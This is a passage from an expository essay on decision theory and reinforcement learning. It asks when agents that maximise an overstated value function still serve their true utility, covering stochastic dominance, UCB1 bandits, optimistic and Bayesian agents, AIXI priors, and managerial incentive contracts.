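Maximising the same V can still fail Manski's standard. Suppose the walker can bet on rain or on sun, and a winning bet has a true utility of 1 and a losing bet 0. The bet on sun wins with probability 0.7 and the bet on rain with probability 0.3, so the bet on sun stochastically dominates. But V triples utility in rain, so the bet on rain has an expected V of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the bet on sun, and the walker takes it. This choice would maximise expected true utility under some beliefs about the weather, but not under the known probabilities.

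Manski accepts some surprising consequences. In one example, a farmer has three fields. The first can grow corn or soy, the second can grow soy or lie fallow, and the third can grow corn or lie fallow. In each field, corn earns 2 in one state and −1 in the other, soy earns −1 and 2, and lying fallow earns 0 in both. A farmer who plants corn in the first field and soy in the second, and leaves the third fallow, has apparently preferred corn to soy, soy to fallow and fallow to corn. Expected utility theory doesn't allow strict preferences to form a cycle like this. But the plan earns 1 in either state, while every plan without a cycle earns 0 or less in at least one state, so Manski sees nothing irrational in it.

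Defenders of expected utility reply that preferences that look harmless individually can cause problems in combination. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, applies this reply to a well-known pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No expected utility function fits both preferences, though neither preference alone violates dominance.

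Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two choices such a person will face, and the gamble they prefer in each pair costs a dollar. If a dollar is too little to change their mind, they pay it however the coin lands. Before the toss, their plan gives them a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, less a dollar in every case. Choosing the other gamble each time would have given the same chances without the fee.

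Gustafsson's argument assumes that there is no possible situation in which rational preferences force someone into such a plan. Manski's principle gives a reason to reject this assumption, because most people will never face that coin toss. Manski does grant that an agent who really faces a series of choices should take the later ones into account. Gustafsson's argument also doesn't establish expected utility theory. As Gustafsson acknowledges, the theory needs a version of the axiom that requires notably stronger assumptions. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises an earlier argument of this type by Peter Hammond and constructs a related one. None of this counts directly against the walker who takes the umbrella, because that walker does maximise expected utility, with V as the utility function.

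A different argument poses a more direct problem for the walker. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice but shows that it is often less permissive than it looks. Many agents care about a total, such as their wealth at retirement or the amount of good in the world, and most of that total doesn't depend on the choice they are making. If they are uncertain enough about that part, the option with the higher expected utility can come to stochastically dominate the other.

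Suppose the walker cares about total utility over a year, and the rest of the year contributes an independent random amount from a double-exponential distribution with mean 0 and mean absolute deviation 10.

| Chance that utility is at most | Umbrella alone | Nothing alone | Umbrella plus rest of year | Nothing plus rest of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 49% | 46% |
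| 4 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 55% |

The umbrella is the safer option when we consider this choice alone. Once we include the rest of the year, then for each possible total, not only the three in the table, taking nothing has a smaller chance than the umbrella of ending at or below it. Taking nothing therefore stochastically dominates the umbrella, so the walker's choice fails Manski's standard when we apply it to the year's total.

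Tarsney also shows that background uncertainty is less likely to have this effect when an option's higher expected utility comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Stochastic dominance then often permits either choice. An agent that turns down such a gamble because its V overstates a safe option may still be choosing rationally with respect to U by Tarsney's standard.

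## Learning agents that act on overstated values

In most of the examples so far, an agent chose once, using a fixed V. An agent that chooses repeatedly can revise V after seeing the reward from each choice. Many learning algorithms therefore overstate values on purpose, pick the option with the highest estimate, and use the result to correct that estimate.

### Two slot machines

Suppose an agent can play either of two slot machines as often as it likes, and each play pays between 0 and 1. Machine A pays 0.9 on average and machine B pays 0.6, but the agent doesn't know these averages. U is a machine's true average payoff.

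An agent that always plays the machine with the better record can settle permanently on the worse one. If every play pays either 0 or 1 and the agent starts by trying each machine once, there is a 6 per cent chance that A pays 0 and B pays 1. A's average is then 0 and B's stays above 0, so the agent plays B forever and earns 0.3 less per play on average than it would from A. The mistake lasts because the agent underrates A and so never plays it again to learn more. Overrating a machine is easier to correct, because the agent then plays it and sees what it pays.

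Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, present an algorithm called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", that makes use of this difference. It plays each machine once and from then on plays the machine with the highest value of

V = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of plays of that machine. The second term is a bonus for lack of information. It shrinks when the agent plays the machine and grows slowly while the agent plays the other one.

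The table shows the six plays UCB1 makes after the first two. To keep the arithmetic simple, each machine here pays exactly its average every time.

| Plays so far (A, B) | V of A | V of B | Next play | Gap at the machine played | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2.08 | 1.78 | A | 1.18 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 1.95 | 2.08 | B | 1.48 | 0.3 |
| 2, 2 | 2.08 | 1.78 | A | 1.18 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | 1.94 | 1.87 | A | 1.04 | 0 |
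| 4, 2 | 1.85 | 1.94 | B | 1.34 | 0.3 |
| 4, 3 | 1.89 | 1.74 | A | 0.99 | 0 |

V is above U for both machines in every row. As with any V that dominates U, the regret from each play is therefore at most the gap between V and U for the machine played. The bound is useless at this stage because the gaps are around 1 and no play can lose more than 0.3, but the gaps shrink as the plays accumulate. If the run continues, B, the worse machine, gets about 78 of the first 1,000 plays, 157 of the first 10,000 and 232 of the first 100,000, so each tenfold increase in plays adds fewer than 80 plays of B.

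### Why the losses grow so slowly

Real payoffs vary, so V is not certain to be above U. However, by a standard inequality, the probability that the average of n payoffs falls short of the true mean by √(2 ln t / n) or more is at most 1/t⁴, which is one in ten thousand when t is 10. The same limit applies to averages that are too high by that much. The proof by Auer and his co-authors then runs roughly as follows.

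1. Suppose no average is wrong by more than its bonus. Then V is at least U for every machine, and it exceeds U by at most twice the bonus.
2. The regret from a play is at most the gap at the machine played, so it is at most twice that machine's bonus.
3. Let Δ be the amount by which a worse machine's U falls short of the best machine's. Each play of the worse machine costs Δ, so UCB1 can choose it only while Δ ≤ 2√(2 ln t / n). This means that n is at most 8 ln t / Δ².
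4. Rounding and the rare cases in which an average is wrong by more than its bonus add at most 1 + π²/3 plays on average, or about 4.3, however long the agent continues.

After T plays, the expected loss from a worse machine is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δ + 4.3Δ. For machine B, this bound is 247 after 10,000 plays, while an agent that plays only B has an expected loss of 3,000. The total loss keeps growing, but the average loss per play falls towards zero. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no method can make the total grow more slowly than the logarithm of T.

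The size of the bonus is somewhat flexible. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents UCB1 with √(3 ln t / 2n), which is a little smaller. The bonus needs to fall as n rises without vanishing for a machine that the agent neglects. According to *Extended UCB Policies for Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2011), if the agent plays a machine less often than on the order of ln t times, that machine's bonus eventually becomes large enough to make the agent try it again.

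The guarantee comes from this feedback, and dominance alone would not provide it. Consider an agent that knows both averages exactly but always adds 0.5 to B's. Its V is 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, so V dominates U, and the agent plays B forever. It observes that B's rewards average 0.6, which is 0.3 less per play than A's, but no observation lowers the bonus.

An agent can also learn without optimism. Auer and colleagues analyse one that usually plays the machine with the best record and sometimes picks a machine at random. If the chance of a random pick stays constant, the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. If the chance falls like 1/t, the losses grow only logarithmically, but the designer must know a lower bound on Δ. In simulations of 100,000 plays, this method almost always did best when well tuned, but its performance deteriorated quickly when it was not. A refined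 version of UCB1 did about as well in most cases without tuning, although Auer and colleagues couldn't prove a bound on its losses.

Optimism also works when actions affect which situations the agent meets next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation*, study an agent that acts in episodes with a total reward of at most 1. It first estimates that every action in every situation is worth 1. After each episode, it fits new estimates to its data and adds a bonus, which is largest for actions unlike those it has tried. These estimates overstate the best achievable value everywhere, so they are a case of pointwise dominance. Wang and colleagues prove that total regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per episode again falls towards zero. They assume that the agent's family of functions can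 represent its own updated estimates.

### Optimism as a form of rationality

An agent that plays B because it knows little about B doesn't seem to be maximising expected utility. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) ask which axioms of rational choice would have to change to allow this behaviour.

A bet is a list of payoffs, one for each possible outcome. Under the strict axioms, an agent either accepts or rejects each bet, accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the opposite side, accepts any combination of acceptable bets, and accepts sure gains. These axioms imply that the agent judges every bet by its expected payoff under a single set of probabilities.

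The optimistic axioms let an agent accept both sides of a bet, though if it rejects one side it must still accept the other. It must also reject sure losses and any combination of bets that it rejects individually. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent can be described by a set of probability distributions and, apart from borderline cases, accepts a bet if its expected payoff is positive under at least one of them.

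Suppose the agent thinks a coin's chance of heads could be 0.4 or 0.6. It accepts a bet that wins 0.9 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because the expected payoff is 0.14 if the chance of heads is 0.6. It accepts the same bet on tails for the same reason. Anyone who could get it to take both bets at once would make a sure profit of 0.1. Sunehag and Hutter answer that an agent in a sequence of decisions doesn't take several bets at a time. They add that if only those who bet see the outcome, an agent has to bet to learn anything.

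These axioms still rule out some exploration. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the agent has no reason to try the first, even to learn more about it. Some algorithms would try it anyway, because in some phases they choose whichever option is most uncertain. But an optimistic agent may prefer an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 to one worth between 0.7 and 0.8. Someone who maximises expected utility and considers all values in each range equally likely would choose the second, because its average is 0.75 and the first option's is 0.525.

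When the agent chooses policies, its uncertainty is about the environment, which determines what it observes and earns after each action. Let M be the set of environments that the agent considers possible, and let J_ν(π) be the expected return of policy π in environment ν. The optimistic agent maximises

V(π) = the highest J_ν(π) for any ν in M.

If the true environment μ is in M, then V(π) is at least as high as the true utility U(π) = J_μ(π) for every policy π.

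Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove that this agent eventually acts optimally if M is a finite set of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment and policy with the highest return and follows that policy until it observes something that the environment rules out. It then discards the environment and picks again. Since M is finite, the agent can discard only finitely many environments. After the last discard, the chosen environment correctly predicts everything the agent sees, so its policy earns exactly the return that V assigns to it. V is then tight at its own maximiser, which guarantees zero regret from that point on. The agent may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, but this does no harm, because V is never lower than the return another policy could earn.

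In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent's future return is more than ε below the best available. The agent falls short only during a limited period before each contradiction, so with |M| environments and a discount factor γ there are at most

(|M| − 1) × (−ln(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

such steps. With ten environments, γ = 0.9, a highest possible return of 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 414 steps.

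The bound grows with the number of environments, which is often very large. An observation with twenty features, each fixed at 0 or 1, allows about a million environments, so the bound is 48 million steps. Sunehag and Hutter therefore describe environments by laws, each of which predicts only part of an observation. Forty laws, two for each feature, are enough in this example. One contradiction can rule out a law and every environment that relies on it, so the bound falls to 921 steps.

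When environments involve chance, observations may never rule one out completely. The agent therefore discards an environment once the probability that environment assigns to the observed history falls below z times the highest probability assigned by any environment in M. By the 2012 theorem, the agent's return eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best available, with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1). For ten environments and z = 0.001, this bound is 99.1 per cent.

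### Traps

These guarantees compare the agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position, however bad that position is. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent can therefore meet this standard by destroying itself, because nothing it could do afterwards would be any better.

In an example of Hutter's, one action leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does first is the worst possible choice in one of the two environments, and it finds out which environment it is in only when it can no longer change the outcome. With UCB1, a large gap between the overstated and true values of the chosen option leads to one bad play and then shrinks. In Hutter's example the first action fixes all later rewards, so shrinking the gap afterwards doesn't help.

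Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in any environment in M and then be optimistic about the rest. This protects the agent from some traps, but it may also rule out the best action, and in Hutter's example it would rule out every action. The bounds are directly informative only when the agent can always recover, meaning that the best achievable future is equally good after every history, as it is with the slot machines.

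### Averaging over environments

A Bayesian agent takes an average over environments instead of the most favourable one. It gives each environment ν a positive weight w_ν, with the weights adding up to 1, and maximises

J_ξ(π) = Σ w_ν J_ν(π),

where ξ stands for the weighted mixture. If rewards are never negative, every term is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true environment:

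J_ξ(π) ≥ w_μ J_μ(π) for every policy π.

Dividing by w_μ gives V = J_ξ / w_μ, which dominates U = J_μ. Since w_μ is a positive constant, V has the same maximisers as J_ξ. Every Bayesian agent of this kind therefore maximises a function that dominates the true utility, but it may never learn to act well.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The old button always gives a reward of 0.5. The new button always gives a reward of 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. The agent gives the good environment a weight of 0.05, which is its true probability, and discounts the future by γ = 0.9.

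| Policy | Return in the good environment (U) | Return in the bad environment | J_ξ | V = J_ξ / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the old button | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Try the new button, then keep the better one | 10 | 4.5 | 4.775 | 95.5 |

The agent presses the old button. Since this gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, the agent learns nothing about which one is real, and the weights stay at 0.05 and 0.95. It therefore faces the same decision at every step and never tries the new button. It gets half of what it could have had, even though V overstates the value of every policy. An optimistic agent with the same two environments in M would try the new button at once, because pressing it is worth 10 in the more favourable environment.

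### Why prediction is easier

The same inequality is enough for a forecaster. Let μ(x) be the true probability of a sequence of observations x, and let the forecaster use the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x). Then ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) for every x. A common measure of a forecaster's error is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

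−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) − ln w_μ.

The forecaster's total log loss thus exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most −ln w_μ. If w_μ is 0.05, the bound is 3.0 for a sequence of any length.

This limit is useful because probabilities add up to one. A forecaster that gives too much probability to one outcome must give too little to another, so no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. The expected excess loss on each day is therefore never negative. If these daily excesses add up to at most 3.0, they must shrink towards zero, so the forecasts become good.

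Returns, unlike a forecaster's probabilities, don't have to sum to a fixed total, so V can overstate the return of one policy without understating that of another. V can therefore be at least as high as the true return for every policy and still rank the policies in any order. A forecaster also sees the outcome whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

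The agent with two buttons correctly predicts the return of 5 that it gets from the old button. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that Bayesian agents generally learn to predict the value of their own policy, but not of actions they don't take. J_ξ is thus tight at the chosen policy, but it doesn't dominate U, because it assigns 4.775 instead of 10 to trying the new button. V dominates U but isn't tight, because it assigns 100 instead of 5 to the old button. The guarantee of zero regret requires a single function that both dominates U and is tight at the chosen policy.

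Sunehag and Hutter prove that a Bayesian agent comes to act almost optimally if, in addition to the mixture inequality, the highest J_ξ is eventually at least as large as the highest J_μ after every history. The first condition makes J_ξ accurate for the agent's own policy, and the second makes it high enough:

U(chosen policy) ≈ J_ξ(chosen policy) = max J_ξ ≥ max U.

One way to meet the second condition is to add a very favourable environment to the mixture. Suppose the agent assigns a weight of 0.02 to a third environment in which the new button gives a reward of 50, and reduces the weight of the bad one to 0.93. Trying the new button then has a J_ξ of about 14.7, which is above the true maximum of 10, so the agent tries it and finds that it gives a reward of 1. Sunehag and Hutter use the same remedy for an agent that must cross several unpleasant positions to find out whether the last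 one is worth reaching. They also show that an agent with several mixtures needs only one of them to be optimistic enough at any time.

### When a Bayesian agent does learn to act

A Bayesian agent can also succeed without optimism. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, derives a bound by looking at regrets instead of returns. Maximising J_ξ also minimises the weighted average of a policy's regrets in the different environments. No regret is negative, so this average is at least w_μ times the regret in the true environment. If some policy has regret R_ν in each environment ν, the Bayesian agent's regret in the true environment is therefore at most

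(Σ w_ν R_ν) / w_μ.

Here the mixture overstates a loss, up to the constant w_μ. Minimising an overstated loss limits the true loss, just as maximising an understated utility guarantees a minimum true utility.

Trying the new button once has no regret in the good environment and a regret of 0.5 in the bad one. The bound is therefore 0.95 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 9.5, which rules nothing out, because the agent can lose at most 5. If the agent instead acts for a fixed number of steps without discounting, the bound is still 9.5, but never trying the new button has a regret of 0.5 per step in the good environment. Over twenty or more steps, that adds up to at least 10, which exceeds the bound, so the agent must press the new button at some point.

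Hutter generalises this. If some policy's average regret per step goes to zero in every environment that the agent considers possible, the Bayesian agent's does too. Such a policy exists for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state, but not for the class of all computable environments, because it contains traps.

### Bad priors

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gives every computable environment a positive weight, which is larger for environments that a shorter program can simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI has the highest possible expected reward averaged over these environments, but not in each one separately, and that no computer can calculate exactly what it would do.

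The length of a program depends on the programming language. For prediction, switching languages changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter use two priors, or sets of initial weights, to show that no such result holds for action.

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent whose utility depends on only a fixed number of steps. Leike and Hutter design a language in which every program begins with a string of random bits that scramble the agent's actions. All action sequences then have the same expected result, so every policy maximises J_ξ, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

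The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, however poor. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it mixes two environments:

- One, with a weight of 1/(1 + ε), behaves like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first departure it pays 0 forever.
- The other, with a weight of ε/(1 + ε), is the usual mixture.

AIXI expects a return of at most ε/(1 + ε) from departing from the policy, so it follows the policy as long as the policy's expected return is above ε. Nothing it sees along the way can lead it to depart, because both environments give the same probabilities for its observations while it follows the policy. With ε = 0.01, it would stay with a policy whose expected return is 0.02 even if another action would lead to a reward of 1 at every step. Yet the change of prior hardly affects prediction. The usual mixture keeps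 a weight of 1/101, so the total log loss on any sequence rises by at most ln 101, about 4.6.

Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third digit right. AIXI then earns a third of the possible reward, while random guessing earns half on average. Leike and Hutter prove that some versions of AIXI come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a standard measure of intelligence, the average return over all computable environments, weighted by a fixed prior. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come close to the highest score if one chooses the prior to suit it.

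They also show that a weaker claim in AIXI's favour gives very little reason to prefer it. Hutter had proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But the same is true of every policy when the class includes all computable environments, because if two policies ever act differently, some computable environment gives the first a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the second a reward of 0.

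Leike and Hutter call the languages behind their two priors unnatural, so their theorems show that AIXI can fail but not that it usually would. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural, and the agent with two buttons failed without any contrived threat. Some tasks also avoid the problem, because an agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by the threat of later punishment. In that case, AIXI does learn to predict sequences well.

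Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions other than total reward and examine a related source of error. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities they give to what comes next can add to less than one. AIXI's usual formula counts the missing probability as zero reward, as if the agent had died. In one example, a risky action pays 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction, while a safe action always pays 1. With a discount that halves the weight of each successive reward, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If the missing half meant only that the hypothesis had stopped making predictions, and the rewards continued, the risky action would be worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter argue that reading the missing probability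 as ignorance is as natural as reading it as death, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

### Restoring exploration

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for Bayesian agents that fail because they don't explore. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the two-button example, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of selecting the good environment, so the agent sooner or later tries the new button. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy even when chance plays a role. To conclude that average regret also goes to zero, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from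 its mistakes.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, get a similar guarantee from a simpler form of exploration. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment. It uses a weighted mixture of predictors to predict its future return after each available action, and takes the action with the highest predicted return. With a small fixed probability τ, it picks an action at random instead.

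The proof relies on the mixture inequality for prediction. If the mixture contains the correct predictor, its forecasts become accurate for the histories that the agent produces. Random actions extend this accuracy to other behaviour. With |A| actions, the agent takes each one with probability at least τ/|A|, so every short departure from its usual behaviour has some chance of occurring, and badly wrong forecasts about it would show up as errors. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's return eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best available, if τ and the agent's other settings suit that ε. When returns are scaled between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001.

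The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and the agent never stops making random moves. The theorem also compares AIQI with the best policy from AIQI's current position, so the comparison leaves out the loss from any earlier random move into a trap. For the two buttons, random exploration is clearly worthwhile because a bad try loses only 0.5. If the new button broke the machine in the bad environment, trying it would be worth 10 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. That is an average of 0.5, compared with a certain 5 for not trying it, so the Bayesian agent's refusal would be sensible.

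AIQI also has to generate its own experience. If it learns from a record of somebody else's behaviour, it learns what each action was worth given that person's later actions. That value may be far lower than what the action is worth to someone who continues well. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this situation even when a successful policy exists, whereas AIXI succeeds whenever any policy can.

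## When aiming at a different utility serves the true one better

An agent's aiming at V can be good by the standard of U even when its choices do not maximise U. For example, a firm's owners can profit from employing managers who care about revenue, even when those managers do not pick the most profitable project.

### When another aim can't help

Suppose an agent is unbounded, meaning that it always picks a maximiser of the function it aims at. Suppose also that its environment is fixed, meaning that its aim affects neither the menu nor the true utility of any option. The agent then gets U(x_V) if it aims at V and U(x_U) if it aims at U. Since regret is never negative, no aim yields more true utility than U itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that the same holds for learning agents, so that a designer gains nothing by giving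 an unbounded agent a reward other than the designer's own.

The proof needs both assumptions. If other agents react to what an agent aims at, then an agent that aims at V faces a different situation from one that aims at U. And if the agent has limits, it may not reach x_U by aiming at U.

### Two firms and a bonus

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study owners who care only about profit and ask what they should tell their managers to maximise. Take two firms that make the same product. If they produce Q units between them, each unit sells for 12 − Q more than it costs to make. The managers choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time, so firm 1's profit is

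U = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂).

For a given q₂, this is highest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 4 units and each firm earns 16.

Now the owner of firm 1 tells its manager to maximise profit plus 3 for every unit produced, and firm 2's manager knows this. The new aim is V = U + 3q₁, which dominates U because output is never negative. If a unit costs 3 to make, V is revenue. Firm 1's manager now maximises V by choosing q₁ = (15 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's manager expects firm 1 to produce more, which makes extra units less profitable for firm 2, and so produces less. Both managers are choosing the best output by their own aims, given the other's output, only when firm 1 produces 6 units and firm 2 produces 3.

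| Bonus per unit (firm 1, firm 2) | Outputs | Margin per unit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3, 0 | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| 2.4, 0 | 5.6, 3.2 | 3.2 | 17.92, 10.24 |
| 2.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The bonus raises firm 1's profit from 16 to 18, but its manager still doesn't maximise profit. Against a rival that produces 3, the most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn 20.25, so producing 6 has a regret of 2.25. However, the rival would have produced more than 3 against a manager known to maximise profit. The rival's lower output is worth 4.25 to firm 1, and the manager's overproduction loses 2.25 of that.

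Firm 2's owner can use a bonus too. If the rival's bonus is b, an owner's best bonus is 3 − b/4, so each bonus is the best reply to the other only when both are 2.4. Each firm then earns 11.52, compared with the 16 each would earn without bonuses. If one owner alone dropped the bonus, that owner's profit would fall further, to 10.24.

In Fershtman and Judd's contracts, the manager maximises a weighted sum of profit and revenue. With a unit cost of 3, a bonus of 2.4 is equivalent to putting 20 per cent of the weight on profit and 80 per cent on revenue. An owner could instead order the manager to produce a set quantity, which would influence the rival without changing anyone's aim. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners write contracts before they know how strong demand will be, and so want a manager who can adjust to it. They concede that without this uncertainty their result would be unconvincing,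 since both owners could order the ordinary output of 4 and do better.

Understating the true utility can also serve it better. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. Owners then want less aggressive managers, so they penalise sales, which puts V below U. Suppose each firm sells 12 − 2p + p′ units when its own margin is p and its rival's is p′. The best penalties are about 0.55 per unit, and they raise each firm's profit from 32 to about 33.3. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast between quantity and price competition.

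The gain also depends on having a rival worth influencing. In the quantity example with n firms, owners settle on a bonus of 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1), which is zero for a monopoly, 2.4 for two firms, about 1.07 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred.

### Which aims survive

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that in most strategic settings competition doesn't weed out players who maximise something other than their true payoff. Economists have often defended the assumption that people and firms maximise their own payoffs by saying that it does. In the paper's model, randomly paired members of two large populations play a game. Each player maximises the true payoff plus a bias, which may be positive, negative or zero, and players with higher true payoffs become more common. For almost every game and almost every kind of bias that the model covers, some amount of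 bias helps the player who has it, and the population doesn't converge to zero bias.

The two-firm example shows why. Suppose firm 1's bonus is only 0.1. If firm 2 kept producing 4, firm 1 would produce 4.05 and lose just 0.0025 of profit, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. But firm 2 also cuts its output a little, and firm 1's profit responds much more to that, so firm 1 gains about 0.13 overall. With a penalty of 0.1 instead, firm 1 would lose about 0.14. Because the direction of the bias matters, the theorem is only that some bias of a given kind raises the true payoff. It covers games in which actions vary continuously and the equilibrium isn't at the edge of the permitted range.

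Aims that survive selection needn't be good for the population. Heifetz and colleagues analyse a game much like the one between the two firms, except that a unit of the rival's output lowers a player's margin by b instead of 1, with b between −1 and 1. With a starting margin of 12, the population converges to a bias of

12b²/(4 + 2b − b²).

If b is 0, the players don't affect each other and the bias disappears. As b approaches 1, the bias approaches 2.4, the bonus the two owners chose, and payoffs fall towards 11.52, whereas unbiased players would earn about 16.

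Critics object that this requires players to see each other's preferences. If firm 2 can't see the bonus and keeps producing 4, a bonus of 3 lowers firm 1's profit from 16 to 13.75. Heifetz and colleagues list five papers showing that maximising true payoffs is stable when nobody can observe preferences at all. They answer that observation needn't be perfect, and give an example in which biases survive even if each player sees the other's bias only with a random error of limited size. They have no general theorem for noisy observation, because such games usually have many equilibria.

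Players may also be able to respond to a bias without seeing it. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) point out in a companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, that under suitable conditions players reach the same equilibrium by repeatedly playing their best reply to each other's last action. If the firms start at 4 units each and firm 1 has a bonus of 3, their outputs move to 5.5 and 4, then to 5.5 and 3.25, and approach 6 and 3. This defence works for long relationships but not for a single meeting between strangers.

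A different objection applies even when preferences are visible. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes mutants that behave like everyone else towards ordinary members of an inefficient population but cooperate with one another. In the firms' case, mutants would produce 4.8 against ordinary firms and earn the usual 11.52, but when two mutants met, each would produce 3 and earn 18, so they would spread. They need a more complicated strategy, though, and the paper suggests that the difficulty of learning and carrying it out could matter in evolution.

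### Agents with limits

A different aim can also help when nobody reacts to it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate the reward that an agent learns to maximise from its "fitness", the measure by which a designer evaluates it or natural selection favours it. They call a reward function optimal if a given agent achieves at least as much expected fitness by learning from it as from any other candidate. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly, and how much better it does depends on the agent's limits.

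Sorg and his co-authors tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The true reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird can plan as far ahead as necessary, but it can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just found empty.

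The researchers searched for the best weighted sum of two rewards. One was for eating, and the other was for recency, which was higher the longer the bird had gone without taking the same action in the same situation. They ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, true reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
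| Random moves | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited agent, best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

With the true reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to recency. Dividing both by 0.147, which doesn't affect the bird's choices, gives the true reward plus a bonus of up to 6.7 per step. The bonus is never negative, so V dominates U. The bonus can be several times the reward for eating a worm, but it keeps the bird touring the corridors, so the bird eats thousands of times as many worms as it does with the true reward alone. Unlike UCB1's exploration bonuses, it doesn't fade as the bird gains experience, because the worm keeps moving.

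In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. It never needed to plan more than 8 steps, so at depths of 8 or more no other reward could improve on the true one, as the proof for unbounded agents implies. At a depth of 0, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, a better reward helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect this pattern to hold for other kinds of limits too.

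A useful bonus can also be too large. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on an agent that had to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function favoured opening boxes as well as eating, so the agent had already learned to find and open boxes when food appeared. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open more of the time, but it often didn't stop to eat.

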